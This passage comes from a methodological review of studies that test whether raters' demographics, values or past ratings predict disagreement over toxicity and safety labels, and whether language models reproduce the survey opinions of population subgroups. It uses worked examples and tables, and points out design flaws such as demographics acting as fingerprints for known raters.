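All the test comments were new, but their raters also appeared in the training data. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising toxic and non-toxic labels.

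| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35–44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences between models is statistically significant, and the same is true for education and sexual orientation. Models given random groups predicted raters as well as models given their real demographic groups.

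Orlikowski and colleagues relate this to the ecological fallacy of judging individuals by their group's average. Earlier research found that White raters were more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but many White raters don't. Even a real difference between groups may not improve predictions for individuals. Suppose older raters label 75% of a certain kind of comment toxic and younger raters label 65% toxic. The best guess is "toxic" for both groups, so knowing a rater's age doesn't change the prediction. A score that only counts correct labels will miss this kind of difference.

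The baseline was also hard to improve on because it had about 17 training ratings from each person. In the worked example, when the rater is new, demographics explain 4% of the total variance through leniency. After 17 ratings, the model can estimate leniency well enough that demographics would add less than 0.1%. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little when a model already has a modest number of someone's past ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still be a useful starting point for predicting individuals.

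### Rare profiles as fingerprints

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested new raters. They combined five datasets containing 2,614 US raters and about 147,000 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The offensiveness and politeness ratings come from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES-350. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, and gave it the rater's gender, age, race and education in words. They ran every setting 30 times.

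| Input | New texts, known raters | New raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text and demographics | Small but consistent gain over text alone | Negligible gain |
| Text and ID | Much larger gain | Negligible gain |
| Text, ID and demographics | About the same as with ID | Negligible gain |

To find out why demographics helped only with known raters, the researchers compared raters whose demographic profile was unique with raters whose profile was common. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, while only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. Adding demographics improved predictions most for the unique profiles and brought no consistent gain for the common ones, apparently because the model was using rare profiles to identify individual raters.

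Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible reading, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgments more. The new-rater test can't fully rule this out, because when only one person has a profile, the model has no one else with that profile to learn from.

The number of raters also limits what the new-rater test can show. For offensiveness, the model learned from only 183 people. The regressions suggest that demographics explain perhaps a tenth of the variance in leniency in POPQUORN. With 183 raters and 16 columns of demographic answers, an ordinary regression would lose about 9% of the variance in leniency to estimation error, so its predictions for new people would barely improve even though the effect was real. A fine-tuned language model works differently but also has few people to learn from. The sentiment data are more informative because the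 model learned from 1,036 raters and still gained almost nothing from their demographics.

Some of the advantage of IDs may come from recognising careless raters. Orlikowski and colleagues describe the safety data as coming from 104 people, but their training and test sets contain 123. The extra 19 are probably those the makers of DICES-350 dropped for low-quality work. A model with IDs could easily predict the labels of someone who rated every conversation the same way.

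### Predicting how much raters disagree

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) report in *Everyone's Voice Matters* that demographics help to predict disagreement, but they predicted a different quantity, the share of raters who disagree with the majority on a text. This share is 0 if everyone agrees and 1/3 if one rater out of three dissents. They had rater demographics for two datasets. In SBIC, three people judge whether a post is offensive, and in Social Chemistry 101, five people estimate how widely others share a moral judgment.

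A language model received either the demographics of all the raters at once or those of one rater at a time. The table shows mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Input | SBIC | Social Chemistry 101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.086 | 0.056 |
| Text and all raters' demographics | 0.086–0.087 | 0.065–0.073 |
| Text and one rater's demographics | 0.033 | 0.009 |

One rater's demographics help a lot, but the whole group's don't help at all, which is odd because the group's include that rater's. Wan and colleagues suggest that the one-at-a-time format resembles how people annotate and gives the model more examples. But the format also copies each text once per rater, and every copy has the same correct answer. They don't explain how they divided the copies between training and test data. If copies of one text ended up in both, the model could have memorized the answer.

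Another of their results makes this more likely. On Social Chemistry 101, the text plus a single attribute (age, education, race or gender) gave an error of 0.008 or 0.009, and the text plus all the attributes together gave 0.009. If the gain came from demographics, gender alone would be unlikely to provide all of it. The comparison using the whole group's demographics doesn't have this problem, and it shows no gain.

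Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, also aim to predict disagreement. Their neural network, DiADEM, learns a weight for each demographic attribute and combines the weighted attributes with the item. Training penalises it for mispredicting how much an item's ratings vary. On DICES, predicted and actual disagreement correlated at 0.75. DiADEM did better than prompted language models and other neural networks on both DICES and VOICED, a dataset about political offence. Race and age received the largest weights in both datasets.

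A correlation of 0.75 means the predictions account for 56% of the variation in how contentious the items are. Much of this predictive power could come from the text, because a conversation about lynching is likely to divide raters more than one about gardening. The correlation doesn't measure how well demographics predict who takes which side.

The weights are also hard to interpret. In DICES-350, knowing a rater's ethnicity narrows the panel from 104 people to about 20, compared with about 35 for age band and about 50 for gender. A network that used attributes only to recognise known raters would therefore also rely most on race and age. A test on new raters would show whether DiADEM does this, but Shetty and colleagues don't say in their abstract whether they ran one, or whether any of the competing models used rater IDs.

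### A mixture of demographic experts

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compares its model, DeM-MoE, with one that knew the raters' identities, which makes DeM-MoE harder to dismiss. DeM-MoE is a mixture of experts, meaning a network with many small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that chooses among them. It has as many experts as there are demographic groups. For each prediction, the gate receives the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics, and picks two or three experts. The aim is for raters from similar groups to share experts, so that the network can learn from one rater's judgments how a similar rater might respond.

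Xu and colleagues predicted individual ratings in five datasets and measured the average distance between the predicted and true ratings. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, DeM-MoE had the smallest error in every comparison by demographic group. It also had the smallest error in most comparisons on offensiveness and on a new dataset in which people judge how doctors talk to patients. On politeness, it tied with the best models in the comparisons by gender and education. On safety, a fine-tuned Llama model did best, which the researchers attribute to the weak influence of demographics in that dataset.

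DeM-MoE was compared with a model that had rater IDs but no demographics, so its advantage doesn't come only from recognising individual raters. However, its architecture and training penalties also differ, and either could improve its predictions without help from demographics. Retraining DeM-MoE with demographic profiles shuffled among raters would separate the effect of demographics from the effects of these other differences, as the random groups did for Orlikowski and colleagues.

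In four of the datasets, 85% to 92% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data. In the toxicity data only 40% did, and there DeM-MoE beat every competitor. This may mean that demographics help predict how new raters will respond, but the published scores don't separate new raters from known ones.

### Small gains for new raters

*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) provides a better test. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, split so that no rater or comment appears in both the training and test data. It has more than 72,000 training labels, far more than the new-rater tests in *Beyond Demographics* had.

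They report AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "hateful" label higher than a randomly chosen "not hateful" one. A coin toss gets 50%. Unlike a count of correct labels, AUC can improve when demographics shift a probability from 65% to 75%. POPQUORN has too few raters for such a strict division, so they held back only comments from that dataset.

| Model | Hate speech, new raters | POPQUORN, known raters |
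| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.60 | +7.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| BERTweet | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa | −0.11 | −0.22 |

The figures are changes in AUC, in percentage points, from adding demographics to the text. For new raters, the largest gain is 0.6 points, on a model that scored 85.5 without demographics. Most gains on POPQUORN are several times larger. Cai and Zafarani attribute this to POPQUORN having few training comments and to many of its comments being contentious. The gains are probably also larger because demographics can act as fingerprints, identifying raters who were in the training data.

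One model used demographics mainly when it was uncertain from the text alone. It gained 0.32 points on the hate-speech data, slightly more than BERTweet gained with ordinary demographic inputs. Its predictions improved for contentious comments but sometimes got worse for comments that all raters agreed on.

Cai and Zafarani also varied how they split the data into training and test comments. Demographics tended to help most when raters mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. In one favourable split, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled demographics lowered it slightly. This small gain therefore depended on the real link between raters and their demographics.

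The paper's most direct test of disagreement takes two people who labelled the same comment differently and checks whether the model gives a higher probability of "hateful" to the one who chose that label. The text is identical for both, so it can't help the model tell them apart. The model consistently did better with real demographics than with shuffled ones.

### Individuals and averages

Demographics may also look more useful for predicting the average judgment of many people than for predicting one person's. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models each judgment as the sum of a baseline for the text, a demographic shift and an individual remainder. If the remainders are independent across raters and have variance σ², averaging n raters reduces that variance to σ²/n, or 4% of σ² for 25 raters. Averaging raters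 from the same group does not reduce the shift they share.

They tested this on DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE. Adding demographics to the prompts of untrained models left balanced accuracy for individuals at about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but reduced the squared error for the average verdict on a text from 0.191 to 0.132. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) likewise reports better predictions of toxicity at the group level, using only raters' group membership.

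But averages may improve even if the model can't identify which raters disagree. Suppose 30 of 100 raters find a comment offensive. A model given only the text may predict "not offensive" for all 100, so the squared error in its predicted share is 0.09. If adding rater profiles leads it to predict "offensive" for 20 raters, the error drops to 0.01, even if none of those 20 found the comment offensive. Wang and colleagues found that text-only models overestimated consensus and that adding profiles reduced this.

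The models also show some evidence of real demographic knowledge. Japanese raters in D3CODE call fewer texts offensive than average, but one model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would object to a text on a historically sensitive subject. Across many texts, however, the models predicted such exceptions less than four percentage points better than chance.

Demographics seem to offer little information for predicting individual raters' judgments. After correcting for chance, Wang and colleagues calculate that no single demographic attribute explains more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES, though several attributes together could explain more. Overall, two raters agree 63% to 71% of the time, and the rate for pairs from the same group differs by at most 3.1 percentage points from the rate for pairs from different groups.

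### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Predicts | Test raters | Includes a model with rater IDs but no demographics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Individual labels | Known | Yes |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Individual ratings | Known and new, tested separately | Yes |
| Wan and colleagues | Amount of disagreement | Not separated | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Individual ratings | Known and new, mixed | Yes |
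| Shetty and colleagues | Individual labels and amount of disagreement | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| Cai and Zafarani | Individual labels | New for hate speech, known for POPQUORN | On POPQUORN |

Differences in testing explain much of the conflict. Demographics can improve on text alone because they help identify raters the model has already seen, but they can fail to improve on rater IDs because a person's past ratings already reveal more. *Beyond Demographics* found both results with the same raters. The toxicity data fit this pattern. Group layers did not help when the model had trained on all 5,002 raters, while DeM-MoE did well with more than 17,000 raters, most of whom did not appear in both training and test data. The architectures also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

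Demographics sometimes predict ratings better than rater IDs do. On POPQUORN with known raters, a model that Cai and Zafarani trained scored an AUC of 71.5 with rater IDs and 72.3 with demographics instead. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions but IDs made them worse than using the text alone. A model has to learn what each ID means from that person's ratings, but it can learn what "aged 60 to 69" means from everyone in the age band. IDs may therefore do badly when raters have judged few texts or when the model uses the IDs poorly.

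The most reliable evidence on new raters comes from the hate-speech corpus, where demographics usually raised AUC by less than one point. That is about what we'd expect if each attribute explains only a few per cent of the disagreement. But this result is about hateful language, and none of these studies tested whether demographics predict which of two helpful chatbot answers a new rater will prefer.

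## Matching language models' opinions to population subgroups

Opinion polls record what thousands of people think about guns, religion or immigration, along with their age, income and race. Since 2023, researchers have put the same questions to language models and checked which groups' answers the models resemble. It's tempting to read the results as evidence of how much groups disagree, but that merges three questions:

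- Whose average answers does a model resemble if the prompt doesn't mention any group?
- How much do people in different groups actually differ?
- If the prompt gives a person's age, religion or other characteristics, does the model answer as that person would?

The share of disagreement that demographics explain depends only on how much people differ, so we can calculate it from the polls without a language model. The best-known scores for comparing models' opinions with those of subgroups don't measure this share or test predictions for individuals.

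### How OpinionQA measures similarity

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research with OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls by Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 groups, such as Catholics, widowed people and Democrats.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Santurkar and colleagues showed nine models each question with lettered options, read off the probability of each letter except the one for refusing to answer, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They compared the results with the share of each group that picked each option.

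The measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, counted in steps along the answer scale. If a whole group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that answers "not at all" is three steps away.

| Answer | Group | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal | 40% | 10% | 25% |
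| A fair amount | 30% | 70% | 25% |
| Not too much | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 25% |

To turn the group's distribution into Model A's, we move 30% of the answers one step, from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", and 10% two steps, from "not at all" to "a fair amount". The distance is 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.50. OpinionQA converts this into an alignment score, which it averages over all the questions:

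alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

With four options, Model A scores 1 − 0.50/3, or 0.83. Model B also has a distance of 0.50, so it gets the same score, although it gives every option the same probability. A model can therefore score in the low 0.80s without containing any information about the group.

### Which groups the 2023 models resembled

The models in the original study are obsolete, but their scores show how the measure behaves. OpenAI's ada was a small model trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-003 was also trained on human feedback.

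| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 0.805 | 0.679 |
| Democrats | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.800 | 0.698 |
| Men | 0.826 | 0.697 |
| Women | 0.816 | 0.701 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people. It also made text-davinci-003 so confident that it typically gave one option a probability above 99%. No group's answers are that uniform, which is probably much of the reason the much smaller ada model scored higher with every group.

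How closely a model's answers match those of two groups is a poor guide to how much the groups disagree, because a model can be equally far from two groups that are far from each other. Republicans and Democrats are almost exactly the same distance from ada, for example, but that doesn't mean they agree about guns. Two groups' answers must differ by at least as much as their scores do. For the parties and text-davinci-003, that minimum is only 0.039.

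Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which group to imitate, on 500 questions where groups often disagree. They specified the group in three ways and, for each question, used the model's score from whichever way worked best. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but by similar amounts for all groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

### Countries

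Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They used a different measure of distance between answer distributions, which ignores the order of the options. By default, the answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those from the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

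Naming a country in the prompt shifted the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and so did about 31% of Americans. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74%. It gave "acceptable" 0.5%, though 42% of Russians chose that answer. On this question, the model's answer changed as if a person's country strongly predicted whether they would say "unacceptable", though it predicted little.

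Durmus and colleagues concede that a national average hides the variation within a country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) measures some of that variation by asking people in five countries whether someone should follow a local custom or their own preference, for instance when a guest would rather keep their shoes on. Participants agreed with each other least when judging situations in their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice, but their probabilities correlated only weakly with how divided people were, at most 0.24.

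### SimBench's scores for groups

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and tested 45 models. Their score corrects the weakness that let Model B do well. It uses the total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match, and compares the model with an even spread over the options:

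score = 100 × (1 − TVD from people to model / TVD from people to even spread)

A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In the invented example, 40% of the answers would have to change to match Model A and 20% to match an even spread, so Model A scores −100. The published scores divide by the average for the whole dataset, which prevents extreme values on single questions. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

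Hu and colleagues took questions from five large surveys, choosing those that demographic groups answered very differently. They compared each model's score for a group with its score for the whole population on the same question. Five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower on average when the prompt specified a group.

| Characteristic in the prompt | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
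| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models match the opinions of religious and ideological groups least well. But a model that ignored the group label and reproduced the national answers would produce a similar pattern if religious groups differ most from the nation and men and women differ least. So the small loss for gender doesn't show that models capture how men and women differ. We'd have to check whether models predict a group's answers better with the label than by reusing the national figures.

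SimBench also found that, across 13 pairs of models, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with broad consensus but lowered them on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this training concentrating a model's probability on one answer.

### Agreement with individual raters

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, asked whose judgments models resemble when labeling text. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, including both POPQUORN tasks, and checked whether each label matched each rater's. The prompts didn't mention any group.

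The estimated chance that a model agreed with a rater from a given group stayed between 46% and 55%. The group that models agreed with more varied by task. They agreed slightly more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, and with non-White raters in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among raters about a text predicted model-rater agreement far better than demographics did. Much of that is arithmetic, because when raters split evenly between two labels, either label matches only half of them.

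A model's agreement with two demographic groups can't differ by more than the groups' own ratings do. If 40% of White raters and 35% of other raters call a comment toxic, and a model does too, its agreement is five percentage points higher among White raters. Since demographics explain only a few per cent of the disagreement in POPQUORN, no model could have agreed much more with one group than with another on that dataset.

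Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. Their categories are too coarse to support that conclusion, because they divided raters only into White and non-White. Combining Black and Hispanic raters could hide real differences, because in POPQUORN one group's average offensiveness score was above White raters' average and the other's was below it.

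### Matching a group without knowing its members

A hypothetical model perfectly matches the opinions of every group in an invented poll. Half of the respondents are younger and half are older, and their answers largely overlap.

| Answer | Younger | Older |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A great deal | 30% | 20% |
| A fair amount | 35% | 30% |
| Not too much | 20% | 25% |
| Not at all | 15% | 25% |

If the model gives exactly these percentages for each group, its OpinionQA score is 1 for both. But if we ask it to predict one person's answer, its best guess is "a fair amount" in either group, which is right for 35% of younger people and 30% of older people.

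The model could instead draw each person's answer at random in their group's proportions. That would reproduce both columns but match the person's actual answer only 26.5% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing among the four options with equal probability. If we number the answers from 1 to 4, age explains 2.7% of their variance.

None of this lowers the alignment score, because the score depends only on the percentages. We could shuffle the younger people's answers so that most people ended up with somebody else's opinion, and the model would still score 1. Better models can't fix this, because the prompt doesn't contain the information that separates one younger person from another.

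### What newer models get right

Testing whether a model can predict individuals requires comparing its answers with those of individual people, as Hu and Collier did in their persona-prompting tests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did this in *When Synthetic Users Fail* with four models, the most capable of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

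Their main benchmark is a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same characteristics.

| Method | US survey | World Values Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6, giving one answer | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, giving a probability for each option | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |

The figures are the share of individual answers that each method predicted correctly. The table had an advantage because Chen and colleagues built it from other respondents' answers to the same questions, and the prompts didn't include those answers. Sonnet's probabilities still came very close to the overall distribution of answers in the US survey, but it predicted individual answers no better than the table did.

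Current models can usually predict the direction of differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between groups in recent surveys, all larger than sampling noise. The models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, counting answers that repeated the national figure as half right. A statistical model built on demographics was right 77% of the time. This test is lenient, though, because a model that predicts a gap of 40 points passes even if the true gap is 4.

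Language models look less accurate in tests that measure the size of their errors. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers created a "digital twin" of each of several thousand panel members, a simulated respondent with the same characteristics, and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer for it. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was 16 points for Republicans, 14 for Democrats and 15 for Black Americans. It was larger for every group reported than for the whole population, as we'd expect if errors in opposite directions cancel when the groups are combined. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) makes the same point about earlier simulations, in which averages were roughly right but the relationship between a characteristic and an answer was sometimes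 reversed.

Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups, but erased differences on some questions. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins said that China benefits more than the US from trade between them, compared with 42% of real Americans. Such high agreement among the twins leaves almost no disagreement for any characteristic to explain.

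### Why partisan questions look predictable

Simulations tend to look most impressive on questions that divide the parties, where the prompt often includes the person's party or ideology. OpinionQA lists both among its demographic traits. Scores also differ most clearly between groups defined by these two traits. For text-davinci-003, they varied by 0.060 across ideological groups, 0.006 across age groups and 0.004 between men and women.

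Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares real and simulated approval of President Trump in April 2026. The last column is a calculation that assumes the two parties have equal numbers of supporters.

| | Republicans who approve | Democrats who approve | Variance that party explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real respondents | 69% | 5% | 44% |
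| Digital twins | 88% | 8% | 64% |

Knowing a person's party is enough to guess their view of the president, and the twins' profiles probably contained more than party affiliation. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the experiment included only people who had also completed Pew's survey of political types.

Suppose the prompt gave only the person's age, and 55% of older people but 45% of younger people were Republicans. If age mattered only through party, 40% of older people and 34% of younger people would approve of Trump. Age would explain about 0.4% of the variance in approval, roughly a hundredth of what party explains. A good result from a prompt that contains both age and party is therefore almost no evidence about age. The same problem affects Hu and Collier's result for the 2012 election.

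Including party and ideology in a prompt can also lead a model to overstate their influence when the question isn't partisan. Chen and colleagues included both in their prompts for the US survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the shares were about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% among simulated ones.

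Some of this exaggeration comes from asking for a single answer. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals trust banks, political views explain 1% of the variance. A model that always gives the likelier answer will say that every conservative trusts banks and every liberal distrusts them, which raises the share to 100% even if the model's estimates of the percentages are correct. But asking Sonnet for probabilities didn't reduce the typical exaggeration. Small samples also contribute, because the models answered for only about 100 people per question. With seven categories of political views, chance would add as much as 6 percentage points to the share, which could account for much of Sonnet's typical excess of 8 to 10 points but not for the figure on banks.

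## Values and attitudes as predictors

Researchers can ask raters about their values and attitudes as well as their age, gender and ethnicity. The answers might explain disagreement that demographics don't, which would mean that the share explained so far is low because studies recorded the wrong characteristics. Otherwise, more questionnaires won't help much.

### Racist beliefs and ratings of racist posts

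In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social-media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions about seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, for example, the researchers asked how much the raters agreed that "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States".

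The table shows how these answers correlate with the average racism score each rater gave the anti-Black posts. The last column squares the correlation, which gives the share of the variance in those averages that the answers explain.

| Kind of predictor | Measure | Correlation | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographics | Race (Black vs White) | Not significant | – |
| Demographics | Gender (women higher) | 0.17 | 3% |
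| General values | Traditionalism | −0.24 | 6% |
| General values | Empathy | 0.29 | 8% |
| General values | Altruism | 0.44 | 19% |
| Politics | Conservative leaning | −0.44 | 19% |
| Attitudes to the topic | Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | 22% |
| Attitudes to the topic | Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 28% |
| Attitudes to the topic | Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% |

(The paper gives the gender gap as 0.34 standard deviations, which converts to a correlation of 0.17.)

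Racist beliefs explain about twelve times as much of this variance as gender does. The shares would be smaller for single ratings, because averaging five scores removes some of the noise. If a rater's scores for any two of the posts correlated at 0.5, racist beliefs would explain about 20% of the disagreement over one post. Sap and colleagues also recruited for political diversity, so political attitudes can explain more of the disagreement than they would in a less varied sample.

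They count political leaning as part of a rater's identity, but racist beliefs also explain most of the variance it explains here. The two correlate at 0.70. Based on the published correlations, political leaning alone explains 19% of the variance, racist beliefs alone explain 33%, and the two together also explain 33%, to the nearest point.

The same attitude can also have opposite effects on different posts. Traditionalist raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than other raters did (a correlation of −0.21) and the swearing more offensive (0.25). A regression with one coefficient per characteristic, like Hu and Collier's, would miss most of this difference between raters.

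For posts in African American English, none of the attitude measures correlated significantly with ratings of how offensive the posts were, and racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variance in ratings of how racist they were.

A second study was closer to ordinary data collection, with 173 raters, 571 posts and one question to measure each attitude. In a model with rater intercepts, neither gender nor race had a significant effect on ratings of any type of post. Raters with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a coefficient of −0.185. If the variables are standardised, which the paper doesn't state, this coefficient corresponds to about 3% of the total variance in single ratings.

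### Distance from the judgment

One of the five anti-Black posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. A rater who agrees that discrimination is no longer a problem holds much the same view and is unlikely to call the post racist. The correlation is real, but it mostly links two expressions of one opinion, and we can't learn from it where that opinion came from.

Question order adds to the problem, because raters answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and someone who had just called five posts harmless may have wanted to sound consistent. For the second study, Sap and colleagues kept the question from each scale that had correlated best with ratings in the first, which favours questions that resemble the rating task.

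Predictors can be ordered by how close they are to the judgment. Demographics are furthest away, since a rater's age doesn't depend on the post. General values come next, then attitudes to the topic. Altruism is on the border between values and attitudes, because its two questions are about "social justice" and equality.

Attitudes to the item itself are even closer to the rating being predicted. How offensive a rater found an anti-Black post correlated at 0.79 with how racist they found it, so one answer accounts for 63% of the variance in the other, but this doesn't explain why raters disagree. The same objection applies to the two item attitudes that remained after Maurer and colleagues' analysis of Kumar and colleagues' data. The 63% figure uses individual ratings and includes differences between the posts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the table.

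A rater's past judgments are the predictor most similar to what is being predicted, since they are the same kind of answer from the same person. The best-known attempt to predict raters' judgments from their values also relies on them.

### How value profiles work

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, infer a rater's values from their ratings and test whether the result predicts other ratings by the same person:

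1. They randomly divide each rater's ratings into examples and held-back ratings, with at least two of each.
2. A language model called the encoder reads the examples and lists values and beliefs the rater may hold. This list is the value profile.
3. A second language model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating.
4. They train the decoder on half of the raters and test it on the other half, and repeat this with five random splits.

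In the main results, the encoder is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, used without fine-tuning, and the decoder is a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. For comparison, Sorensen and colleagues train other decoders that receive the rater's recorded covariates, the examples themselves, or nothing about the rater.

They measure what each input contributes by its usable information:

usable information = average of ln P(rating given item and rater information) − average of ln P(rating given item)

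P is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person chose. If knowing the rater raises P from 50% to 60%, the gain is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Like AUC, this measure can improve even when the most likely answer stays the same. But it depends on the decoder. Information that the decoder can't use adds nothing to the gain, and an input that makes its predictions worse gives a negative gain.

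### Results by dataset

| Dataset | Recorded covariates | Value profile | Examples | Profile as share of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpinionQA: political opinions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Kumar and colleagues: toxicity | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES-990: safety | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism: moral judgments | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas-Likert: UK political opinions | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
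| PRISM: choice of chatbot answer | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

On the four large datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the examples. They also contained more usable information than the recorded covariates in every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA.

Only three rows are good evidence about people. The "raters" in ValuePrism are values, rights and duties, so a short text about values describes them almost perfectly. The last two datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the results for these datasets are noisy. The 220% for PRISM illustrates the noise, because a profile written from a rater's examples can't contain more information about the rater than the examples do. Unfortunately, PRISM is the only dataset here in which people choose between chatbot answers.

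The result also depends on the encoder. When smaller Gemma models wrote the DICES profiles, the predictions were worse than those made with no information about the rater.

Every decoder is given the item, so dividing each gain by the decoder's average uncertainty without rater information gives a rough counterpart to the share of disagreement explained. On both the toxicity and safety ratings, recorded covariates remove less than 1% of this uncertainty, profiles about 11%, and examples 14% to 16%. On OpinionQA, the covariates remove 13%.

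Sorensen and colleagues split the covariates in OpinionQA into identity and value columns. The value columns improved prediction by 0.106 nats and the identity columns by 0.015. Political ideology alone improved it by 0.091 nats, race by 0.004 and gender by 0.002. So a recorded characteristic can predict ratings well if it is closely related to the judgment, as ideology is to an opinion about politics.

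The toxicity data had 18 covariates, including politics, the importance of religion and whether the rater had been a target of toxic comments. Using all of them improved the decoder's predictions by only 0.003 nats, while using the importance of religion alone improved them by 0.010. The full set should predict at least as well as one of its members, so the decoder must have failed to use some of the information, and 0.003 is probably too low. For DICES, the decoder also learned from only about 80 raters, too few to learn reliably how each group rates. But even 0.010 is small compared with the gain from a single example of a rater's past judgments, which was 0.016 on the toxicity data and 0.025 on DICES. On OpinionQA, it took between 8 and 16 examples to beat the covariates.

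### Grouping raters by profile

A developer may not want a separate profile for every person. Sorensen and colleagues therefore sort raters into two, four or eight clusters, each described by one profile:

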